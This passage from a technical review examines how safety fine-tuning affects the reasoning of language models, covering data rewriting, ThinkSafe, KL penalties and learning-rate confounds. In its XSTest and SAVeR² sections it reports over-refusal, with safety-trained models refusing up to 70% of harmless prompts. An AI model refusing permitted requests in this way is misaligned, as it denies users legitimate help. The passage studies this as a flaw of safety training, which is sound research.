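Rewriting recovered about 77% of the reasoning lost with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1. The small gain for STAR-1 makes sense if mismatch is the cause. DeepSeek-R1 generated STAR-1's traces and the traces used to train the s1.1 models to reason, so STAR-1's original text was fairly similar to what those models had been trained on.

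However, s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on STAR-1, far more than the three points that Wang and colleagues measured on R1-7B. The models and tests differ, but so does the learning rate, which was 5e-5 here and 1e-5 in the STAR-1 paper. The drop with R1-ACT was 37 points here and only three in its own paper, which used QLoRA. DGR may partly be repairing damage that gentler training would have avoided.

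The safety scores for R1-ACT also call for some caution, because on a fourth test, BeaverTails, a different judge model rated about 40% of the responses harmful for both versions of the dataset. Rewriting STAR-1 cut the same rate from 17.1% to 4.8%.

In the earlier experiment, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the rewritten share of DirectRefusal increased. A second experiment used only original examples, and increasing their number from 100 to 600 lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. Both experiments apparently used MATH500, and both seem to include a run on 600 original examples, yet accuracy on that run was 29.0% in the first and 16.4% in the second. If the settings were the same, repeated runs can differ by more than 12 points. The gain from rewriting is three times as large, so it is unlikely to be noise, but the 3.4-point gain for STAR-1 could easily be noise.

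Xie and colleagues also trained on ten original examples from each dataset. "Answered" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model didn't refuse.

| Training data | Examples | Safe (%) | Answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| | 1,000 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| | 1,000 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 43.8 |
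| | 959 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

They take this as evidence that the model already knows what is harmful and that safety training mainly activates this knowledge. But after training on ten STAR-1 examples, the model refused 70% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which suggests that much of what it learned was to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. The model trained on the full R1-ACT dataset refused fewer harmless prompts because that dataset includes 100 harmless examples, while the sample of ten had none.

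There are no XSTest scores for models trained on rewritten data, so it is unclear whether DGR reduces over-refusal. There are also no reasoning scores for the ten-example models. Training on even 100 original examples lowered s1.1-7B's MATH500 score by about 25 points, so using fewer examples is an obvious remedy to test alongside rewriting.

### ThinkSafe: generating the traces from scratch

ThinkSafe, which Lee and colleagues introduced in January 2026, needs only prompts, whereas DGR needs an existing set of safe responses to rewrite. For each harmful prompt, ThinkSafe adds an instruction to refuse because the prompt is harmful, then records the model's trace and answer. For harmless prompts, it records the model's normal response. Llama Guard removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest with the added instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse harmful prompts without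 being told to.

The mathematical argument for this starts with the probability α that the model already gives a safe response to a prompt. Let π₀ be the model before safety training, π₀⁺ its distribution over responses once the unsafe ones are removed, and r the distribution of any training data made up only of safe responses. Then

KL(r ‖ π₀) = −log α + KL(r ‖ π₀⁺)

The first term is unavoidable if the model is to become safe. It is about 0.7 if the model is already safe half the time, and 3.0 if it is safe 5% of the time. The second term is zero only if the data has the same distribution as the model's own safe responses, so data from another model usually increases it.

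ThinkSafe's instruction also adds to the second term, because it changes which safe responses the model prefers. For example, if a model's safe responses are normally 80% brief refusals and 20% longer explanations, and the instruction makes the two equally likely, the second term is about 0.22. ThinkSafe's data stays closer to the starting model than another model's data if the instruction distorts the responses less than the other model's style does. Lee and colleagues note that a smaller KL divergence doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

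ThinkSafe tested its method with LoRA on seven models, using SafeChain's prompts. Average reasoning scores changed by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. The method also had the best combined safety score, which counts both harmful answers and over-refusal, on six of the seven models. The exception was R1-8B, where STAR-1 was safer but left reasoning three points lower.

Some of the gains in reasoning have little to do with self-generated text. On Qwen3-8B, all six methods tested, including DirectRefusal, scored higher than the original model. ThinkSafe works less well on models that are bad at refusing even when told to. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, it only reduced the share of StrongREJECT prompts that got harmful answers from 82% to 74%.

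The team compared ThinkSafe with two methods that train on new responses generated throughout training. GRPO rewards safe responses in the proper format. In on-policy self-distillation, the model generates responses and learns to match the token probabilities that a frozen copy of itself, given the refusal instruction, assigns to them. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B. The safety score averages three harmful-answer rates and the XSTest refusal rate, so lower is better.

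| Method | Safety score | Reasoning (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 48.2 | 45.0 | |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |

On this model, self-generated data gives most of the benefit of on-policy training with less than a tenth of the compute. The KL term, which applies only to harmless examples, closes nearly all of the remaining gap.

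Fixed data may not always be as good as on-policy data. ThinkSafe's traces come from the starting model, so they match the model's output less closely as training changes the model. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch causes some of the safety tax. With full fine-tuning on five models, their on-policy method gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than ThinkSafe, especially on the smaller models. But they also searched 30 instructions for the ones that best turned unsafe responses into safe ones, which may explain part of the gain.

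### Longer traces or more familiar text?

DGR's result on DirectRefusal is the best evidence that length isn't the main factor. In Xie and colleagues' example, the rewritten trace is "For safety, I must not answer this question," which is eight words instead of six. If this example is typical, average reasoning rose by 30 points with almost no extra thinking in the data. But the paper doesn't give the average length of the rewritten traces, and some could have been much longer and still passed the filter.

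Comparing datasets by trace length suggests the same conclusion. In the R1-ACT experiments, training on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, STAR-1 or R1-ACT gave R1-7B average reasoning scores of 67.1%, 71.2% and 69.5%, respectively. The corresponding scores for R1-8B were 61.1%, 56.0% and 59.8%. SafeChain has by far the longest traces, but it produced the lowest score on R1-7B and the highest on R1-8B.

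Most of a long trace may also have little to do with refusing. Fu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B's token probabilities with and without a safety instruction on 500 harmful prompts. The difference was greatest in the first ten tokens of the response and faded after about 30. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the loss in on-policy self-distillation for safety. The remaining tokens mostly reflect style, and training on them should do little harm if the style is the model's own.

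Traces can still improve safety. When Wang and colleagues removed them from STAR-1, the share of safe responses fell from 90% to 54% on the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation and from 95% to 90% on R1-8B. Chat models showed the reverse, and Llama-3.1-8B was safer after training without traces (98%) than with them (91%). Both kinds of model did better with training data in their usual output format.

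The variety of the rewritten data is a more serious alternative explanation for DGR's gains. A model can easily learn to give DirectRefusal's one repeated sentence in response to everything. Rewriting produces many different sentences, which might help even if another model wrote them. Xie and colleagues didn't test this by having another model do the rewriting.

The closest substitute is an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which two small models generated safety data for each other. Training on this data lowered reasoning in both. A DeepSeek distillation lost accuracy even though its data came from Qwen3-1.7B, which is better at reasoning. Neither the variety of the data nor the quality of the source's reasoning explains that result well, so it favours the explanation that training on text from a model's own distribution preserves its reasoning.

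Text similarity provides only limited evidence that unfamiliar training data causes a loss of reasoning. Xie and colleagues compared each trained model's MATH500 responses with the original model's, using measures of shared wording and meaning. Models with more similar responses also had higher accuracy. But a model that refuses to answer a mathematics problem will score badly on both similarity and accuracy, so low similarity may be a result of lost reasoning. Large weight updates could also lower both. Testing the cause would require measuring how unfamiliar the data is before training, and varying that while holding prompts, length and variety fixed.

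Lee and colleagues measured the data's perplexity before training, which is lower when the model assigns the text higher probability. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.14. Yet after LoRA training, the model's average reasoning score was 64.4% with ThinkSafe and 65.0% with STAR-1, compared with 64.9% at the start. Training on less predictable text evidently doesn't always reduce reasoning, at least when LoRA keeps the update small.

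It is also unclear which kind of familiarity matters. DGR shows the model the old trace but not the user's question, so the rewrite isn't what the model would think on reading the request. In the published R1-ACT example, the original trace opens with "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out", much as DeepSeek-R1's traces do, while the rewritten trace opens with a formal refusal. According to the explanation in *Reasoning Structure Matters*, losing that opening should have hurt reasoning, but average accuracy doubled.

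## KL penalties and training on the model's own outputs

A KL penalty directly limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, while rewriting safety data in the model's own words does so indirectly. Reinforcement learning may also limit drift, even without a penalty, because the model trains on text it has just written.

### The two directions of KL divergence

For two probability distributions P and Q over responses y,

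KL(P ‖ Q) = average of [log P(y) − log Q(y)], with each y sampled from P

KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The samples come only from P, so swapping P and Q usually gives a different number. Let π₀ be the model before safety training and π the model during it. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is called the forward direction, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is called the reverse.

Suppose the original model solves half of its geometry problems with coordinates and half with similar triangles, and after training it uses coordinates 99.9% of the time. The forward KL is then 2.8 and the reverse KL is 0.69. As the share of problems solved with similar triangles approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL never exceeds 0.7.

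If half of the trained model's responses are a stock sentence that the original model wrote one time in a million, the reverse KL is 6.2 and the forward KL is 0.69. So the forward direction mainly penalises losing old behaviour, and the reverse direction mainly penalises adding behaviour that the original model almost never showed. For very small changes the two are nearly equal, because they have the same Fisher approximation.

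### Where beta enters the loss

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

GRPO uses the reverse KL because it already samples its responses from π. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective depends only on the reward, not on the starting model.

The same β can give the KL penalty quite different relative weights in different training runs. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 otherwise, and the model refuses 30% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the division more than doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty.

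The penalty also grows with length, because KL adds up over tokens. A drift of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over a 100-token answer and 100 over a 10,000-token trace. With β at 0.05, the penalty would be 0.05 for the answer and 5 for the trace, five times the largest possible reward. Sun, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.001 for most of their SAVeR² models, which would reduce the penalty on the trace to 0.1.

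DPO has no separate KL term. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The bracket measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response. For σ to reach 0.9, the bracket must reach 2.2 if β is 1, but 22 if β is 0.1. A larger β therefore means less movement, as in GRPO. The protection is weaker, though, because the loss involves only the two responses in each pair. The model can lower the probability of both and shift it to text that appears in neither.

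Plain SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the training examples, a loss that doesn't include the starting model π₀. *Retaining by Doing* notes that this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the training data to the model. SFT therefore pulls the model towards the data, however far the data is from the starting model.

Developers can add a KL term to SFT, but they then need the reference model's probabilities for every token, which takes an extra forward pass and usually a second copy of the weights. LoRA avoids the second copy because switching off the adapter recovers the starting model.

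### How a penalty can reduce safety

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives in a few steps. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise:

average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β]

Here r(y) is the reward. Let π\* be the distribution proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. The quantity above then equals KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z. Training can't change Z, and KL is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is

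π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

If the reward is 1 for refusing a harmful prompt and 0 for complying, the formula multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(1/β). The table shows the resulting refusal rates for two prompts, one that the original model refused 30% of the time and one that it refused 0.1% of the time.

| β | Original rate 0.3 | Original rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.007 |
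| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.96 |

A stronger penalty can therefore directly reduce safety, even if training finds the best solution. The reduction is largest on prompts where the model was initially least safe. At the much smaller penalty values common in practice, a model that reached the best solution would almost always refuse, and safety depends more on how far training gets before it stops.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a penalty in either direction leaves a gap of this kind whenever the reference model is imperfect. The paper proposes a narrower penalty, CoKL, that compares the two models only on their correct responses. Applied to refusals, such a penalty would not penalize a rise in the refusal rate from 30% to 100%, as long as the model kept the same mix of refusal styles. This use is speculative,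 because the paper tests CoKL on continual training, not safety.

### Choosing the prompts for the penalty

A model's drift can be large on one kind of prompt and close to zero on another, so a KL penalty's effect depends on which prompts developers apply it to.

On harmful prompts, a KL penalty resists the change that safety training is meant to produce. Raising the refusal rate from 30% to 100% requires a reverse KL of at least −log 0.3, or about 1.2 nats, and the penalty discourages this increase whether or not it harms reasoning. On mathematics problems, the ideal drift is roughly zero, so a penalty there directly targets the damage to reasoning. It conflicts with safety only to the extent that both depend on the same weights.

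Standard GRPO applies the KL penalty only to the prompts in the batch. If a safety phase contains only harmful prompts, raising the penalty coefficient β will reduce safety gains and protect reasoning only as a side effect.

Like replay, a KL penalty on reasoning prompts needs reasoning data, which means both problems and traces on which to compare the model being trained with the original. The traces can probably come from another model, since the KL loss that Marek and colleagues tested worked well both on the model's own text and on text from another model. ThinkSafe also leaves harmful prompts out of its KL term.

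The evidence on adding KL to SFT is mixed. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions with a reverse KL term at strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The weaker penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, while stronger ones could slow learning without restoring the lost abilities. The penalty applied only to responses to the new tasks, where training was meant to change the model.

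*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) had better results with LoRA. A KL penalty of 0.001 reduced forgetting substantially, but a significant amount remained. Adding replay of text similar to the model's original training data cut average forgetting to less than a seventh of its level under standard fine-tuning, and the model learned the new task just as well. The difference between the two studies' results would fit the idea that the penalty must be applied to prompts that use the abilities it is meant to protect, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the prompts.

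Another option is to change the reference model. On-policy self-distillation uses a frozen copy of the model that has been given safety instructions, so minimising KL on harmful prompts moves the model towards safe responses. Fu and colleagues found that this method improved the trade-off most clearly on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation (a gain of 8.85 points) and Qwen3-0.6B (5.49 points). *EOPSA* applies the loss only to the tokens that matter for safety, such as those where a response turns into a refusal. Matching the other tokens would change the model's reasoning with little benefit to safety.

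### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked why reinforcement learning seems to damage old abilities less than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For each task they ran SFT and GRPO with many settings, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO, with a simple reward for success and no KL penalty, left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

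They attribute this to how far each method moves the model on the new task. To test this, they trained a small three-layer network to recognise clothing and to judge whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

Forward KL on the digit images explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the same curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning. Reverse KL explained 93%. Measures of weight change explained much less, with 58% even after weighting the changes by Fisher information on the old task. This is some evidence against judging damage by how far important weights move, although a three-layer network is very different from a reasoning model. For the language models, forward KL explained only 71% of the variation.

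In the most convincing test, several digits counted as a correct answer for "even", so Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which mix of correct answers was closest to what the network already gave and used it as the training labels. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting only by finding solutions close to the original model.

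They attribute this to training on the model's own samples. On the science task, a method that samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones behaved much like GRPO. A method that used both good and bad examples from other sources behaved like SFT, so learning from mistakes doesn't seem to be what protects the model.

Sampling refusals from the model itself can keep it closer to its original behavior than training on a stock refusal. Suppose a model's responses to a harmful prompt are 20% brief refusals, 10% refusals with an explanation and 70% compliance. Training only on the sampled refusals preserves their two-to-one ratio and gives a reverse KL of 1.2, the minimum for a model that always refuses. SFT on a stock refusal that the model gives only once in a thousand responses would give a reverse KL of 6.9.

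Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest perfect solution, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. That solution is also the limit of the formula for π\* as β approaches zero, so under those assumptions, training on the model's own samples gives the same result as an extremely weak KL penalty.

### What Retaining by Doing adds

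*Retaining by Doing* (October 2025) tested the KL penalty itself. The study trained four Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. It measured forgetting on the remaining tasks, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests.

SFT on the Countdown puzzle, using answers from a larger model, raised Llama-3.1-8B's Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on the other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points and the average on the other tasks by 0.5. Removing GRPO's KL penalty, by reducing β from 0.05 to 0, made little difference to the trade-off between the trained task and the others, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

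*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for image tasks. Removing the KL term lowered one of GRPO's scores from 74.7% to 73.6%, which is within the margin of error.

These tests can't show much benefit from a penalty because GRPO caused so little forgetting without one. But GRPO without a penalty did weaken the general abilities of the chat models that Niu and colleagues trained for safety. A penalty may matter more when the reward pushes the model further from its usual behaviour.

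*Retaining by Doing* also found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown, yet its scores on other tasks rose by 0.6 points. After SFT on instruction following, its KL was only 61.1, but its scores on other tasks fell by 26.2 points. KL values from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, so this mainly shows that there is no universal safe level of drift.

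The timing of the samples also mattered. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, while training on new answers generated at the start of each epoch caused little or none. This is less encouraging for ThinkSafe, whose traces all come from the starting model, although its harmless examples act as a form of replay.

### Raising beta or sampling from the model

Together, the two studies suggest sampling from the current model before raising β. Sampling tends to keep the model close to the original without lowering the reward for refusing. Raising β also keeps it close, but at higher values this is partly because the model learns less of the safety behaviour. If reasoning still suffers, adding a penalty on reasoning prompts is a better next step than strengthening the penalty on harmful ones.

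*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers some support for monitoring drift during training, although it measures safety lost during math training rather than reasoning lost during safety training. Models trained for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned on GSM8K lost more safety as their KL from the safety-trained model grew. Their helpfulness began to fall consistently at a KL of about 0.3 per token.

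A model trained only on its own outputs can't learn from refusals it never produces. If it refuses a prompt once in a thousand attempts, a group of five responses has a 0.5% chance of containing a refusal. *Retaining by Doing* also found in simulations that reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the target is far from anything the model currently does. SAVeR² addresses this by starting with SFT on 100 safety examples. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reward was 0.75 with this warm-up and 0.42 without it.

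### Reinforcement learning for safety on reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from chat models learning ordinary tasks, but *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning for safety training on reasoning models. The reinforcement learning runs used REINFORCE++, a method similar to GRPO with a per-token KL penalty, and a reward model that scored the trace and answer together. The prompts came from STAR-1, so SFT on STAR-1 is the fairest comparison. The table shows percentages, with refusals measured on AIR-Bench, a set of harmful requests.

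| Model | Training | Refusals | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None | 26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| | SFT, SafeChain | 25 | 48.5 | 91.1 | 42.6 | 28.6 |
| | SFT, STAR-1 | 59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| | REINFORCE++ | 66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| | SFT, SafeChain | 29 | 57.0 | 95.0 | 67.6 | 39.1 |
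| | SFT, STAR-1 | 51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| | REINFORCE++ | 58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

Reinforcement learning gave the most refusals on both models and kept reasoning intact. But its advantage in reasoning over SFT on STAR-1 was small, averaging 1.4 points on R1-7B and 0.4 on Qwen3-8B. SFT on SafeChain lowered the reasoning average on both models, while SFT on STAR-1 didn't lower it on either. These results therefore show that SFT can damage reasoning, but not that it generally does.

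Jia and colleagues suggest that SFT makes models explore less. R1-7B's uncertainty about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in AIME24 traces was 3.12 before training, 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1 and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. But the SFT model's AIME24 score rose slightly, so lower uncertainty evidently didn't hurt it there.

The benchmarks don't test for over-refusal, and AIR-Bench counts every refusal as a success. The comparison also keeps the KL penalty throughout, so it can't separate the penalty's effect from the effect of training on the model's own responses.

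SAVeR² (November 2026) uses GRPO with four rewards, which measure whether the trace assesses the risk, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. It also adds reasoning problems to the training data and projects away conflicting gradients. The table shows average scores on two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU for three DeepSeek distillations, and average safety for the 7-billion-parameter one.

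| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | Safety (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.4 | 44.0 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 68.7 | 82.8 |
| GRPO, single safety reward | 44.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| SAVeR² | 47.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 | 92.8 |

SAVeR² kept the average within 1.5 points of the original on all three models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO lowered the average about as much as SFT did, so training on the model's own outputs isn't always enough to protect reasoning.

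The ablations remove individual rewards, the reasoning problems and the gradient projection, but none removes the KL term. Training without the reasoning problems lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 93.1% to 90.6% and its LiveCodeBench score from 33.7% to 30.1%, so some of the protection seems to come from replaying these problems. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with a β of 0.01. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, but they don't report its mathematics or coding scores.

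The table also leaves out a problem with over-refusal. Its safety scores match those of a version trained without harmless prompts that sound dangerous. That version refused 48% of such prompts across three tests, while the original model refused 5%. Adding such prompts to the training data cut the refusal rate to 22%, but average safety on two tests fell from 99% to 96%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues also measured KL from the original model and found that it was high throughout responses to safety prompts but very low on general ones. If forgetting depended only on KL on the new task, as *RL's Razor* proposes, that much drift on safety prompts should have damaged reasoning more than it did. But the *RL's Razor* experiments trained only on the new task, while SAVeR² included reasoning problems, which could have kept the drift from spreading to other prompts.

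## How to design a fair comparison

Most safety methods have a setting that trades safety for reasoning. Training for fewer epochs, freezing more weights or raising β tend to preserve accuracy, partly because the model learns less about refusing. A table with one reasoning score per method can therefore put the method that taught the least safety at the top.

Combining safety and reasoning into one number doesn't fix this. Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarise their OGPSA results with an average gain, which works out as the mean percentage change over ten tests. By this measure, ordinary SFT improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 33.9%. About 30 of those points come from one safety test, WildChat, where the score rose from 16.0% to 64.2%. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell by three-quarters, but that lowered the average by fewer than eight points. The researchers advise readers to check the individual scores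 as well.

### Comparing methods at the same safety

In an invented example, replay run with two different settings gives one model that is 90% safe with 58% reasoning accuracy and another that is 96% safe with 52%. A protection method gives a model that is 93% safe with 56%. No model beats another on both measures, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. But a straight line between the two replay models gives 55% accuracy at 93% safety, so the protection method leads by one percentage point.

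A developer could reach that line, on average, by sending each request at random to one of the two replay models. But a single replay model trained to 93% safety might score above the line. If it reached 57%, protection would be a point worse. Training a third replay model to about 93% safety is therefore better than relying on interpolation.

Saving a checkpoint after every epoch, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman did for LoRA, gives more points on the frontier with little extra compute. Averaging the weights from before and after safety training also adds points. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues did this after SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averaged model's safety score on StrongREJECT was 66.7%, compared with 44.8% before training and 90.5% after it. Its score for following instructions was also in between. Averaging needs no extra training, so a protection method should at least beat it.

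Matching methods at a single level of capability loss can still mislead. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bar exam questions and looked for each method's largest gain that kept the loss of general ability within a limit. With a limit of two points, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 8.6. With a limit of three points, they gained 7.3 and 18.5. The gap between the methods grew from 1.3 to 11.2 points when the limit changed by one point, so it is better to report several levels or the whole frontier.

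### The learning rate

The learning rate is probably the biggest confound in this field. When Joshi and colleagues trained the same model to use software tools, two SFT settings scored within about one point of each other on the new task, but the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches kept 9.3 points more of the model's general ability.

They also repeated an experiment from *Retaining by Doing*, in which SFT on general knowledge had caused far more forgetting than GRPO. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and caused almost no forgetting. This weakens the case that training on the model's own outputs is what prevents forgetting. But self-distillation worked across a wider range of learning rates, so part of the advantage of such methods may be that they are easier to tune.

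For safety training on reasoning models, the most useful evidence comes from *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, which Zhang, Loye and colleagues released in 2025 and published at the ACL conference in 2026. Starting from their usual 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless requests, they varied one part of the SFT recipe at a time on R1-7B, whose average reasoning score was 58.4% beforehand:

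- **Amount of data.** Reasoning stayed stable with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples.
- **Source of the data.** Four different models wrote the safety examples, in three styles of trace. Average reasoning was between 58.3% and 60.3% in every case.
- **Learning rate.** They tried rates from 1e-6 to 1e-4 and found that 5e-6 worked best. It gave the lowest or nearly the lowest rate of successful attacks with all three styles.

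A rate of 1e-6 preserved slightly more reasoning but left the model much easier to attack. Higher rates made the model both less safe and much worse at reasoning.

Huang and colleagues ran the Safety Tax experiment at a learning rate of 5e-5, ten times the best rate in this sweep, and reported no other rate. Their 30.9-point loss in reasoning accuracy may therefore be much larger than safety training needs to cause, and it is a poor estimate of the loss from safety training in general.

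The sweep doesn't show how much smaller the loss would have been at a lower rate, because it used a 7-billion-parameter model and safety examples with traces, whereas the 30.9-point loss came from training a 32-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal. That model might also have learned less safety at a lower rate. The learning rate alone can't explain why DirectRefusal did so much more damage than SafeChain, because Huang and colleagues used 5e-5 for both.

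There is also direct evidence that the data matters. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained four models on a stock refusal with an empty trace, along with the usual harmless requests. The table shows average reasoning accuracy and average attack success rate, in percent.

| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
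| R1-8B | 47.2 | 44.3 | 60.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 66.8 | 60.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 73.5 | 54.4 | 52.0 | 26.7 |

R1-7B kept all of its reasoning but became no safer against these attacks. The two largest models lost 13 and 19 points, while safety examples with traces never lowered their scores by more than 3.4. The paper doesn't give the learning rate for these runs. If it was the same for every dataset, which seems likely, bare refusals can seriously damage reasoning at a rate that does little harm with other data.

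The obvious missing experiment is to train s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal at several learning rates. At ten minutes per run on eight GPUs, five rates with three seeds each would take about two and a half hours, plus evaluation time. The result would help judge rewritten data and LoRA, whose baselines also used a learning rate of 5e-5. Both remedies might look less impressive against a better-tuned baseline.

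Lowering the learning rate isn't always enough. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that low rates tend to preserve the starting model's features and abilities. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that a small fixed rate severely limited learning of the new task. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) tested rates from 5e-6 to 2e-5 on four reasoning models. At lower rates, the models generally kept writing valid traces for longer, but they also learned the new task less well. On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B soon stopped writing valid traces at every rate.

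### Equal tuning, data and compute

Using the same learning rate for every method isn't fair. AdamW moves each trainable weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. If a mask leaves a tenth of the weights trainable, each update is only about √0.1, or 32%, as large as in full fine-tuning. The masked model may then keep more reasoning because its updates were smaller, even if the mask froze the wrong weights.

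Research on LoRA shows how much failing to tune each method's learning rate can distort a comparison. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine proposed improvements, tuning each one separately. The best scores were all within one or two percentage points of each other, although the best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten. Fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier LoRA papers they checked had tuned the learning rate.

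In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K at a learning rate of 1e-6, while ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. But when the study varied the learning rate, ordinary LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants. *GeRe* (2025) reports that replay methods also differ in how sensitive they are to the learning rate.

Each method should also get the same number of tuning runs. Suppose two methods are equally good at every setting, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of 4 runs will be about 2.1 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 3.7 points above. The method with 20 runs will look about 1.6 points better only because it was run more often. To avoid this, researchers can choose the settings on one set of questions, then retrain with new seeds and report results on another set.

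Tuning can take only a few runs. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and a moderate learning rate, then trying a lower rate if general ability falls by more than two points and a higher one if it doesn't. This took four runs per task instead of 21, and the resulting settings were equally good on two of three tasks and 2.7 points worse on the third. They also looked for a substitute for testing old abilities, but neither the size of the weight change nor the training loss distinguished the runs with severe forgetting.

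Parameter protection methods use reasoning data. Computing Fisher scores requires reasoning examples, and Niu and colleagues used some for NSPO's projection. Comparing these methods only with training that uses no reasoning data is unfair, because a good result may only show that the data is useful. The natural baseline is replay of the same examples. A fair experiment could set aside 500 long traces and let each method use them for scoring, projection, replay or a KL penalty.

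Compute is harder to equalise, because the gap between methods depends on whether it is measured in training time or tokens processed. In the OGPSA experiments, projection added 67 minutes to SFT, and replay of 10,000 general examples added 136 minutes. But projection raised the number of tokens processed only from 4.0 million to 4.4 million, while replay raised it to 25.2 million. With the same training time as OGPSA, replay could have used about 4,900 of those examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list stronger compute-matched baselines as future work.

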